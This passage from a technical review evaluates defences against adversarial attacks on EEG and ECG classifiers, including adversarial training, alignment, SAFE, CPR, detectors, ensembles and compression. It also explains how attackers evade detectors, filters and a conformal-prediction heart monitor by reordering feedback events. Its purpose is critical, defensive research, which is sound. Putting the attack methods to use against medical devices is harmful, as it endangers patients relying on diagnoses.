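4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The next step needs a new attack because the network has changed.

The four-sample linear classifier from the FGSM example, with weights 1, −2, 3 and −1, shows one such step. It correctly classified the original recording as "abnormal", with a score of 0.4, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 mV lowered the score to −0.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the adversarial example (0.4, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2) multiplied by 0.43 − 1 = −0.57. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 1.11, −1.71, 3.14 and −0.94. The original recording now scores 0.81 and the adversarial example 0.12, so the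 classifier labels both correctly. No weight has changed sign, so a new FGSM attack with the same ε produces the same perturbation, which no longer changes the classifier's answer.

The classifier is still vulnerable to other perturbations. An attack with a budget of 0.12 mV lowers the score to −0.02, which changes the answer again. A dip of 0.3 mV in the third sample alone also changes the answer, but the attack used in training could not have produced it.

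### What it costs

An ordinary training step computes one gradient. FGSM adds a second, which roughly doubles the computation, and PGD with 20 steps makes it about 21 times as much. This is practical for a network as small as EEGNet, but less so for training on users' own devices, which is why *SAFE* uses FGSM. The trained network runs as fast as any other of the same size, so a prosthesis or wearable needs no extra computation to run it.

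The loss of clean accuracy is harder to accept. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) attributes it to adversarial examples contaminating the training data. In an ECG, for example, the absence of the P wave is a sign of atrial fibrillation, and an attacker who can change the signal by up to 0.1 mV can flatten the smallest P waves. Adversarial training would then teach the network to label recordings without P waves "normal". The network would learn to rely less on the P wave, which would make it harder to fool but also worse at recognising real atrial fibrillation.

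### Robust against which attack?

A network can learn to withstand the attack it trains on without becoming robust in general. Chowdhury and Hossain cite a hierarchical network by Aissa and colleagues that reached 99.92% accuracy under FGSM on a public motor-imagery dataset after adversarial training. In Rehman and Shafique's test, EEGNet scored only 57% on unaltered signals from the same dataset. The two tests may have split the data differently, but 99.92% under attack is still suspiciously high. The perturbation may have revealed the correct class, as with Chowdhury and Hossain's own network.

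Robustness does sometimes carry over to other attacks. The ECG model that Jia and Liao trained on PGD examples also resisted their *SCAR* attack, and in a comparison of defences on PTB-XL, training on smooth perturbations scored best. But developers cannot assume this, so a convincing study needs a test attack that differs from the training attack. It should also test people who were not in the training data and report the change in clean accuracy.

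### Aligning the data first

Two early EEG studies showed that defences often reduce accuracy on unaltered signals, according to *A3E* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2024). The first, *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022), compared five defences based on adversarial training, using three large EEG datasets. Plain adversarial training was promising. The second, *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023), compared a wider range of defences.

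In 2024, Chen, Wang and Wu proposed alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) to avoid this loss. It first makes recordings from different people more alike, then runs adversarial training on the result. The usual method is Euclidean alignment. Write each of a person's N trials as a matrix Xᵢ with one row per channel. The method averages how strongly each pair of channels varies together, then removes that average pattern from every trial:

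R = (1/N) · Σᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ

Xᵢ ← R^(−1/2) · Xᵢ

Suppose the channels are uncorrelated on average, and one channel has a typical amplitude of 10 µV in Anna and 5 µV in Ben. Imagining a hand movement weakens the signal by a fifth, to 8 µV in Anna and 4 µV in Ben. Ben's signal would be far too weak for a decoder trained on Anna's, whatever he was imagining. In this simple case, alignment divides each channel by the person's typical amplitude. Both people's signals then have an amplitude of about 1 at rest and about 0.8 during the imagined movement. When channels are correlated, alignment also removes the average correlations, which depend partly on the person's head and the electrode positions.

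Alignment needs no labels, but it needs several trials from each person to compute R. If the perturbation enters before alignment, the matrix R^(−1/2) enlarges it wherever the person's own signal is weak. An attack on an aligned decoder may therefore be stronger than its budget in microvolts suggests.

ABAT's developers reported gains in both clean and robust accuracy across three networks and five datasets. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* says that ABAT "solved this challenging problem" of lost accuracy, but it credits alignment with the better clean accuracy and adversarial training only with the robustness. Adversarial training could therefore still reduce clean accuracy, with alignment making up for the loss. To find out, researchers would have to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using aligned data for both.

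*A3E* extends ABAT by adding copies of each trial with the amplitude changed by 5% and combining several networks trained from different random starting points. Chen, Jia and Wu report that it beat more than ten other approaches in accuracy and robustness on three motor-imagery datasets. But the test was fairly easy for the defence because it used random noise and PGD, the same attack used in training. *A3E* also uses labelled recordings from the person whose signals it will decode, so the results do not show how well it would work for a new user.

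*Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025), the current benchmark, uses alignment as the basis for comparing defences. Wu co-wrote both benchmarks, ABAT, *A3E* and *SAFE*, so the case for alignment rests heavily on one laboratory's work. Rehman and Shafique, who work elsewhere, cite ABAT and the 2025 benchmark, but they tested compressed networks rather than defences.

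### A stricter test on new people

*SAFE*, from January 2026, provides the missing comparison. Jia, Chen and Wu trained EEGNet in 15 ways on five datasets, each time testing on one person left out of the training. They aligned everyone's data in all 15 cases, so alignment cannot explain the difference between ordinary and adversarial training. The table gives balanced accuracy on unaltered signals, in percent.

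| Task | People | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, 6 classes | 10 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 41.9 |
| Motor imagery, 4 classes | 9 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| Motor imagery, 2 classes | 14 | 77.5 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| P300-type, healthy people | 10 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| P300-type, people with ALS | 8 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, so alignment alone did not solve the problem. The loss was between one and three points on three datasets, but almost ten on the six-class task, where all ten people did worse. On the four-class task, average accuracy rose slightly, but individual results varied widely. One person's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, while another's fell from 69% to 62%.

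The full *SAFE* method did better than ordinary training on all five datasets. It is a form of federated learning, in which each person's EEG stays on their own device and a central server combines the trained networks. It has three main parts:

- **Adversarial training:** FGSM with a budget of 0.03 standard deviations.
- **Fresh normalisation:** Networks such as EEGNet rescale their internal signals using averages stored during training. *SAFE* instead recomputes these averages for each batch of trials, including the new person's.
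- **Weight perturbation:** Before each update, *SAFE* shifts the network's weights by about 1% in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the update there and applies it to the original weights. This favours networks whose loss changes little when their weights change.

Jia and colleagues also tested different combinations of these parts on two datasets. The white-box columns show the average over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD. The query columns show the average over the two black-box attacks, Square and RayS. All figures are balanced accuracies in percent.

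| Parts in use | Six-class imagery: clean | White-box | Query | P300-type: clean | White-box | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Adversarial training | 26.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Fresh normalisation | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| Normalisation and weight perturbation | 41.9 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 79.9 |
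| All three | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that adversarial training can improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Adding it to the other two parts of *SAFE* changed clean accuracy by less than 0.05 points on both datasets, while accuracy under white-box attack rose by 12 points on motor imagery and 4 on the P300-type task. *SAFE*'s better clean accuracy comes mostly from fresh normalisation, which by itself was slightly more accurate than the full method on the six-class task.

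The protection is still modest. On the six-class task, where chance is 16.7%, the full method lost a third of its accuracy under white-box attack. Jia and colleagues describe the losses of adversarially trained networks as minor, which fits the P300-type results much better than the six-class results. The P300-type decoder was also less vulnerable to begin with, losing only ten points without any defence.

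*SAFE* lost almost no accuracy under the query attacks, but this is weak evidence of robustness. A network with fresh normalisation and no adversarial training did nearly as well, even though white-box attacks cut its accuracy to 12.9%. Harmful perturbations therefore existed, but the query attacks did not find them. One reason may be that normalisation makes the network's output for each trial depend on the other trials in its batch, which could mislead an attacker who relies on those outputs. An attacker who trained a substitute model might do better, but none of *SAFE*'s five attacks did this.

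*SAFE* normalises test trials in batches of eight, but a wheelchair has to respond to each command as it comes. A live system would have to reuse earlier trials, and an attacker who altered those could disturb the averages used to normalise later ones.

*SAFE* meets two of the conditions for a convincing test better than most studies, because it was tested on new people and the attacks included some stronger than the FGSM used in training. The white-box attacks went up to 0.05 standard deviations, beyond the training budget of 0.03. But every attack used an L-infinity budget. The universal perturbations of Liu and colleagues were four times as large as the largest white-box attack here, and the adversarial filters of Meng and colleagues had no such budget. It is unknown how well *SAFE* would resist either.

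### Penalising sensitivity instead

A cheaper approach is to penalise the network during training for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. This is called input-gradient regularisation, and Ma and Liang have developed regularisation methods of this general kind for ECG networks. A simple version minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

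Minimising the penalised loss with λ = ε is roughly the same as training on FGSM examples. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by approximately the sum of each δᵢ times the corresponding entry of the gradient, so an FGSM step raises the loss by about ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁. For an L2 budget, the corresponding penalty uses the gradient's L2 norm.

In the four-sample example, the absolute values of the original gradient add up to 2.8. With ε = 0.1, the estimated rise in loss from the attack is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. The actual rise was 0.34, because the loss curves upwards between the two points.

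Whether an attack succeeds depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the size of the gradient, because a confident answer can survive a larger shift in the score than a borderline one. For a linear classifier, a more useful measure is the largest shift the attacker can cause divided by the size of the score. The attack can change the answer only if this ratio is above 1. The adversarial training step reduced the ratio from 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 to 0.69/0.81 = 0.85.

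A gradient penalty has the same weakness as training on FGSM alone. It measures the slope only at the recording, so a network can learn to be flat there and steep a short distance away. This is a form of gradient masking, and testing with a one-step attack would overestimate the network's robustness. Tests of such methods should use PGD with random restarts. Methods from image research may also need changes for biosignals. Li and colleagues found that regularisation terms borrowed from computer vision did not work well when added to adversarial training for EEG.

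### Borderline ECGs from children

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, September 2025) examines whether adversarial training can make up for a smaller dataset. Children with congenital heart disease can develop a weak left ventricle, which pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. A network can detect this from an ECG, but the existing model needed more than 120,000 recordings, which few hospitals have.

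Their method attacks only the recordings that the network finds hardest to classify. For each recording, it computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

U(x) = −Σ p(class) · log p(class)

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the network gives each class a probability of 50%, and 0.06 when it gives one class 99%. At each training iteration, the method selects the 30% of recordings with the highest entropy and makes adversarial examples from them. The selection changes as the network learns. Running the 20-step attack on only these recordings saves computation, although the network first has to score all of them.

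The attack changes an ECG through an autoencoder, a network that compresses recordings and reconstructs them. The autoencoder turns the ECG into a list of numbers, the attack changes those numbers, and the autoencoder turns the result back into an ECG. Since the autoencoder learned from real recordings, the output should look more natural than an ECG with jitter added directly to it.

Two details of the published method are odd. Its formula subtracts the similarity between the altered and original ECGs from the quantity the attack maximises, which would push the attack towards less similar ECGs, probably the opposite of what was intended. This term has a small weight, so the effect may be slight. The attack also limits the change to each number in the ECG to 0.5, but it takes only 20 steps of 0.001. Unless it starts from a random point, it can change each number by at most 0.02, so the limit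 never applies.

To imitate a small hospital, Yang and colleagues trained the network on a random 10% of their 124,265 training ECGs. They tested it on 54,230 other ECGs from a test group of 21,068 patients at the same hospital. For detecting an ejection fraction (the share of blood the ventricle pumps out) of 40% or less, the main measure, AUROC, was 0.94 with ordinary training on all the data and 0.88 with ordinary training on a tenth of it. With adversarial training on a tenth of the data, the AUROC was within 0.03 of the full-data result at every ejection-fraction threshold.

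The gains were larger for patients with pacemakers, whose ECGs look unusual because the device triggers the heartbeat. These patients made up only about 2% of the training data, so the small training set would have contained roughly 270 of their recordings. The table gives their AUROC after training on 10% of the data.

| Training method | Ejection fraction ≤ 50% | ≤ 40% | ≤ 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
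| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial, all recordings | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial, changes made directly to the ECG | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Choosing borderline recordings raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04, a smaller gain than adversarial training alone had produced. For the most severe cases, the full method scored 0.67, close to the 0.69 from ordinary training on all the data. Both scores are low for a screening test. A second measure, which is more informative for rare conditions, rose from 0.19 to 0.26 for these cases, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

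Adversarial training probably helped here because it added variety to a small dataset. Yang and colleagues measured how much the training recordings differed from the test recordings in the autoencoder's representation. Mixing original and adversarial ECGs reduced one measure of this difference from 0.395 to 0.329, while adversarial ECGs alone raised it slightly, to 0.402. With the full dataset, where lack of variety was less of a problem, adversarial training gave results similar to or only slightly better than those of ordinary training.

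This differs from the loss of accuracy in most of the EEG tests. Realistic, fairly small changes are less likely to make the label wrong, so they may do less harm to the training data. But the study tested the network only on unaltered ECGs, so it provides no evidence that the network resists attacks. This training did not include the jagged perturbations of plain PGD, which may still fool the network.

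### Would it work for foundation encoders?

None of these experiments trained a classifier on a biosignal foundation encoder. *SAFE* used EEGNet throughout, and the paediatric study used its large pre-trained network only to create the perturbations. The results may not apply to systems built on public encoders such as LaBraM, partly because each step of the attack requires a pass through a much larger network.

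The common practice of training only a linear layer on top of an unchanged encoder limits what adversarial training can do, because a perturbation still moves the encoder's features just as far. The linear layer can learn to ignore the features that move most, but it may need them to separate the classes. Adversarial training of the encoder itself could reduce the movement, but would take much more computation. If the encoder's developer did this before release, everyone who built on it could benefit, but the developer would have to choose a perturbation budget without knowing which tasks or recording devices the encoder would be used with.

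## Do signal cleaning, attack detection or a different network help?

Signal cleaning, attack detection and different networks each help against some attacks, but there is little evidence that any of them stops an attacker who knows about the defence. Cleaning is least effective against smooth perturbations, because they share the heartbeat's frequencies. Detectors catch large perturbations more reliably than small ones. Combining varied networks helps more with flagging predictions that may be wrong than with keeping predictions correct under attack. Pruning a network and rounding its values can reduce the computation it needs, but barely change how vulnerable it is to attack.

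### Why smooth perturbations pass through filters

A low-pass filter removes fast changes and keeps slow ones. It should remove much of a plain PGD perturbation, which adds small square waves to the ECG that Han and colleagues found physiologically implausible. It would remove less of their smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), because the attack has already removed most of the fast changes. At 300 samples per second, SAP's five averaged kernels let through about 94% of a wave's amplitude at 5 Hz, 41% at 20 Hz and 11% at 50 Hz, so a monitor that keeps 0.5–40 Hz would keep most of the perturbation. A filter strict enough to remove it would also flatten the QRS complex.

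Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of itself and its neighbours. With a five-sample window, it turns an isolated spike such as 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0 mV into a flat line. But it changes nothing where the trace rises or falls steadily across the window, because the middle sample is already the median. A smooth perturbation consists mostly of such stretches, so the filter removes little of it.

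A learned denoiser is a network that turns noisy recordings into clean ones. Researchers usually train it on recordings with known noise added, so it learns to remove whatever resembles that noise. A smooth perturbation resembles the ECG more than the noise, so the denoiser tends to keep it.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step T can also treat it as another layer of the network and raise L(θ, T(x + δ), y) instead of L(θ, x + δ, y). *ECGadv* took this approach when it removed the frequencies that a recording device would filter out.

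An attacker can make a smooth perturbation without using gradients. Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, used a boundary attack, which works like HopSkipJumpAttack but takes random steps instead of estimating a gradient. They smoothed each step over 41 samples, or about 137 milliseconds. The attack needed 31,564 queries on average. In 98.3% of 120 cases, the network gave the attacker's class while two physicians still gave the original one. Lam and colleagues described defence against smoothed attacks as largely unexplored.

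An attack on EEG can be a spatial filter, such as the one by Meng and colleagues, which mixes a little of each channel into the others. A band-pass filter cannot undo this mixing, because a linear filter applied identically to every channel gives the same result whether it comes before or after the mixing.

### A comparison on PTB-XL

*CPR* (Jia and Liao, December 2025) provides the most direct comparison of ECG defences under smooth attack. They trained an 18-layer network on the PTB-XL recordings with each of five defences and with no defence, and measured F1 and AUROC.

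| Defence | F1, clean | F1, smooth attack | AUROC, smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| Denoiser ("CardioDefense") | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Training on smooth attacks | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

Median smoothing made no measurable difference. Its gain of 0.009 is much smaller than the standard deviation of either score (more than 0.05). The denoiser did worse than no defence. Jia and Liao attribute this to the denoiser preserving smooth adversarial features, but that would explain a score near 0.532, not one well below it. The denoiser may have distorted the ECG further, or given the attack another set of weights to exploit.

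The two cleaning results are also hard to trace. Jia and Liao cite a 2020 conference paper by Sun and colleagues for median smoothing and a 2021 journal paper by Ahmed and colleagues for CardioDefense, but neither paper appears to exist under the title they give. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (Shao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called CardioDefense, but it is a training method, not a denoiser. It builds on defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predicted probabilities instead of from plain labels. The score of 0.384 therefore does not measure the published CardioDefense, and it is unclear what denoiser Jia and Liao ran.

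The strength of the attack is also unclear, because Jia and Liao do not state the budget or number of steps behind these figures, or whether they computed the gradients through each defence. If they made the perturbations on the undefended network and reused them, the attack was not adaptive, and an adaptive one would probably lower the scores for CPR and randomised smoothing.

Even at face value, the table favours ordinary adversarial training. Jia and Liao call it an "oracle" because it trained on the same attack used in the test. They also object to how much computation it needs, but the extra computation is needed only during training. CPR's main advantage is over randomised smoothing, which has to classify many noisy copies of each recording. Jia and Liao write that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing, but it matched only the F1 score under one attack and provides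 no certificate.

### CPR's waveform mask

CPR tries to make the network diagnose from the heartbeat and ignore everything else. A mask M has the value 1 inside the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and 0 between them. One encoder produces content features z_c, which should describe the disease, and another produces style features z_s, which should describe the background. A decoder D then reconstructs the recording, and training minimises

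‖(x − D(z_c, z_s)) ⊙ M‖² + α · ‖(x − D(0, z_s)) ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies sample by sample. The first term asks both sets of features to reconstruct the waves. The second asks the style features alone to reconstruct the background. Further penalties keep the two sets of features independent and require z_c to stay the same when the decoder combines it with another recording's style.

A final term penalizes changes in z_c under a one-step adversarial perturbation. CPR is therefore partly a form of adversarial training, although Jia and Liao present it as an alternative.

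The mask alone seems to contribute nothing. When Jia and Liao added only the mask to an ordinary network, its F1 under attack was 0.533, compared with 0.532 without it. A simple version with separate content and style features scored 0.608, close to full CPR's 0.613 in the same test. Removing the consistency penalty lowered the score to 0.273, below that of the ordinary network, so the penalty seems mainly to repair a weakness that other parts of the method create. On a second dataset, Chapman-Shaoxing, CPR scored 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.392 for the undefended network.

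This result isn't surprising, because a smooth perturbation can change the P wave or the ST segment as easily as the gaps between beats. Jia and Liao's mathematical proof covers only perturbations that lie entirely outside the mask, and it has a gap. They argue that the encoder will learn to ignore the background because the loss excludes errors there. But the encoder can still use the background of the input to help reconstruct the waves, so its weights on the background need not shrink to zero.

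### Telling altered EEG from genuine EEG

A detector leaves the decoder unchanged and tries to reject altered recordings. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adapted three detectors from image recognition. All of them look at the network's last layer:

- **Dropout uncertainty:** The detector runs the network many times with some of its units randomly switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary.
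- **Local dimensionality:** The detector measures the distances r₁, …, r_k from the recording's features to those of its k nearest neighbours in a batch, and computes −1 / average of log(rᵢ/r_k). Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. An altered recording tends to have a high value because it lies at a similar distance from everything else.
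- **Mahalanobis distance:** The detector measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread within classes.

Chen and Wu tested the detectors on the error and motor-imagery tasks, using the same three networks that Zhang and Wu had attacked. Each test used a person not included in the training data. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which, like *ECGadv*, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's classification. Chen and Wu also tested the detectors on FGSM examples made on a substitute model. The table shows the AUROC averaged over all networks and both tasks, and an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

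| Attack | Dropout uncertainty | Local dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| PGD | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CW | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CW, detector trained on FGSM | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| FGSM from a substitute model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A detector trained on one attack can fail badly on another. The dropout detector trained on FGSM scored 0.36 on CW, so it usually rated altered recordings as more genuine than real ones. The two attacks probably have opposite effects on uncertainty. At the budget of 0.1 standard deviations, FGSM pushes a recording far into the wrong class, where the network is confident. CW stops just past the class boundary, where the network is unsure, and its perturbations had an L2 norm 8 to 19 times smaller than FGSM's. A detector that has learned to flag unusually confident answers will therefore miss CW examples.

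Chen and Wu's results for substitute models understate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the tests included perturbations that had failed to fool the decoder, and missing those does no harm. Still, two of the three detectors did little better than guessing against the most realistic attack in the study.

### What an informed attacker does about a detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can fool it together with the classifier, by maximising

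L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · S(x + δ)

where S is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets its weight. The Mahalanobis distance has a gradient, and so does the dropout uncertainty once the attacker averages over several random runs. Local dimensionality is harder to attack directly, because the nearest neighbours change as the recording moves.

A simpler attack could work against all three detectors. The attacker picks a genuine recording of the desired class and computes a perturbation that gives the victim's recording nearly the same last-layer features. The detectors use only that layer, so they would have little basis for telling the two recordings apart. Matching the features probably takes a larger perturbation than changing the answer alone, so a detector may still make an attack harder.

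Chen and Wu did not test any attack of this kind. In image recognition, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten detectors by 2017, and Chen and Wu note that the dropout detector held up best. Nobody has published an adaptive test of Xue and colleagues' EMG detector, which compares neighbouring electrodes, either. Detection has a more modest use alongside other defences. Chen and Wu suggest combining a detector, which works best against large perturbations and worst against small ones, with adversarial training, for which the reverse is true.

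### Misleading a monitor by reordering heartbeats

A monitor can also indicate uncertainty by reporting every diagnosis it rates as plausible. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, August 2026) showed that an attacker can mislead such a monitor without changing the ECG.

The monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction. For each heartbeat, it lists every class c for which 1 − p(c) is at most a threshold q_c. After physicians verify the beat, the monitor raises the threshold for the true class by 0.072 if the list left that class out, or lowers it by 0.008 if the list included it. On MIT-BIH, a public arrhythmia dataset, the lists contained the correct class for 70–73% of the abnormal ventricular beats that the classifier had missed.

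The attacker delays and reorders the events that precede a chosen beat. Each event is a genuine heartbeat with its verified diagnosis. Delaying the report of a missed ventricular beat keeps the threshold low when the monitor classifies the chosen beat. In one example, the classifier gave a ventricular beat a probability of only 9%, so the monitor would list the ventricular class only if the threshold was at least 0.906. Reordering lowered the threshold from 0.959 to 0.880, which removed the ventricular class from the list. Delaying one miss and moving one confirmation earlier would lower the threshold by about that much.

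| Recordings | Classifier | Attack succeeded | Random reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | Extra Trees | 4 of 6 | 4.4% |
| MIT-BIH | Gradient boosting | 6 of 10 | 12.0% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 5 of 15 | 5.0% |
| INCART | Gradient boosting | 5 of 15 | 4.5% |

These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 30% to 90%. The classifiers were groups of decision trees, not neural networks, but the attack should not need a particular classifier because it depends on the thresholds. It needs full knowledge of the monitor and control over the order in which events arrive. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest ordinary network security measures, such as authenticating timestamps, rejecting feedback that arrives too late and limiting sudden changes in the thresholds. When they allowed events to move by at most four positions instead of eight, successes in the first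 row fell from four to one.

### Ensembles that learn different features

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. If the networks have different weaknesses, a single perturbation should be less likely to fool all of them. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar features, so Wiedeman and Wang used two methods to make theirs differ.

The first method, feature decorrelation, trains three networks in turn. Training the second and third includes a penalty for features that a linear formula could predict from those of the earlier networks. The penalty is based on R², the share of the variation that such a formula explains. It added about ten minutes to almost six hours of training per network.

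The second method, Fourier partitioning, splits the ECG by frequency into two parts that add up to the original signal. One network receives the whole ECG, and the other two receive one part each. The table gives accuracy in percent on the single-lead PhysioNet recordings, with budgets in the same units as Han and colleagues' ε = 10.

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, ε = 10 | PGD, ε = 50 | SAP, ε = 10 | SAP, ε = 50 |
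|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 66.8 | 2.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 68.2 | 15.1 | 68.5 | 12.1 |
| Partitioned | 86.8 | 59.0 | 2.6 | 63.5 | 2.9 |
| Both methods | 85.6 | 59.0 | 5.6 | 67.1 | 3.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 78.6 | 53.3 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 77.4 | 62.4 |

Decorrelation made little difference at ε = 10 and helped somewhat at ε = 50, while partitioning lowered accuracy at ε = 10. Adversarial training helped far more than either. Adding decorrelation to adversarially trained ensembles raised their accuracy at ε = 50 but lowered it on clean recordings.

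SAP with ε = 10 overturned about 18% of the ordinary ensemble's correct answers, while an attack with the same budget overturned 74% of the correct answers of Han and colleagues' single network. Wiedeman and Wang conclude that several models are harder to fool than one, but their attack was much shorter. It took 20 steps in total and switched to a different network at each step, so each network received about seven. Han and colleagues took 60 steps against one network. A longer attack on the ensemble might remove much of the difference.

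The two diversity methods are more useful for recognising errors. Wiedeman and Wang measure the ensemble's uncertainty as

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

This measure is zero when all three networks agree, even if all of them are unsure, and high when they confidently contradict each other. The score is how often the ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all cut-offs for "certain". Under SAP with ε = 50, the ensemble with both methods scored 66% and the ordinary ensemble scored 19%. On clean recordings, they scored 81% and 82%. A hospital could use such an ensemble to send doubtful ECGs to a cardiologist.

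Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy much more on 12-lead recordings with nine classes, from 80% to 58%, while the ensemble with both diversity methods stayed at 80%. Neither withstood strong attacks, and at the two largest attack budgets the ensemble classified no recordings correctly. Its uncertainty score was still 76–77%, but with zero accuracy this score only measures how often the ensemble was unsure, so one that was unsure about every recording would score 100%.

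The attacks took all three networks into account but did not try to keep the uncertainty low. They pushed each network away from the correct class but not towards any particular wrong one, so the networks could give different wrong answers and reveal the attack. A targeted attack that pushes all three towards the same wrong class would make them agree. Until someone tries this, the uncertainty scores apply only to attackers who ignore the uncertainty measure.

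### Networks presented as robust by design

Some researchers have looked for a network that resists attacks because of its structure. Chowdhury and Hossain think their small network is robust partly because its few parameters keep it from learning noise-like patterns. Their own comparison, which includes two sets of FGSM results, casts doubt on this.

| Network | Clean accuracy | After FGSM, ε not stated | Under FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
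|---|---|---|---|
| Their small network | 88.2% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepConvNet | 47.7% | 6.2% | 99.4% |
| EEGNet | 42.4% | 5.3% | 50.8% |
| SleepEEGNet | 24.9% | 1.4% | 44.7% |

In the first set, all four networks lost accuracy. The small network kept far more accuracy than the others, but resisting a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself. In the second set, all four scored higher under attack than on clean data. DeepConvNet's accuracy more than doubled, although it is a deeper, standard EEG network without the features that supposedly make the small one robust, so the training or the test must have caused the higher scores. The networks may have been trained on FGSM examples, since the paper's confusion matrices include a separate "robust model", and they could then have learned to read the correct class from the perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the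 results look unusually strong and attribute them to the spectrograms, consistent training and averaging over ten copies of the network, but none of these explains why an attack should improve accuracy. The test also perturbed spectrogram images instead of the EEG itself, and many of the altered spectrograms may not correspond to any real signal.

Hierarchical networks split the decision into stages. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks for EEG-based Motor Imagery Classification* (Aissa, Lakas and colleagues, 2023) proposed one that classifies movements and recognises attacks. Its 99.92% accuracy under FGSM raises the same suspicion. Samuel and colleagues published another hierarchical network for robust brain-computer interfaces in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, which Rehman and Shafique cite but did not test. A high score for a hierarchical network would not show that the hierarchy helps,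 because adversarial training alone could produce it. A fair test would give an ordinary network the same training and run PGD on both.

A network can also resist PGD because it has no useful gradient. *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series* (2020) proposes networks whose units output only the sign of their input. This output is constant except where the sign flips, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the researchers trained the networks without gradients. Shao and colleagues report that a black-box boundary attack, which needs only the network's predictions, can still fool such a network on ECGs. The resistance to PGD is therefore at least partly gradient masking.

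### Pruning and 8-bit rounding

Rounding inside a network can hide its gradient in the same way. This matters for wearable devices, whose makers often compress networks to save memory and power. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique tested whether compression makes EEG decoders harder to attack or only makes them seem so.

They used two kinds of compression. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and then retrains the network briefly. 8-bit quantisation stores each number as one of 256 levels instead of at 32-bit precision. Developers can round the numbers in a finished network or train the network with the rounding in place. The table gives accuracy on four-class motor imagery, without an attack and under PGD with ε = 0.005 standard deviations.

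| Decoder | Version | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 30% pruned | 57.47% | 23.06% |
| EEGNet | 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, trained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | Full precision | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% |
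| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Compression changed accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point in every case. The difference between the two architectures is about 19 points.

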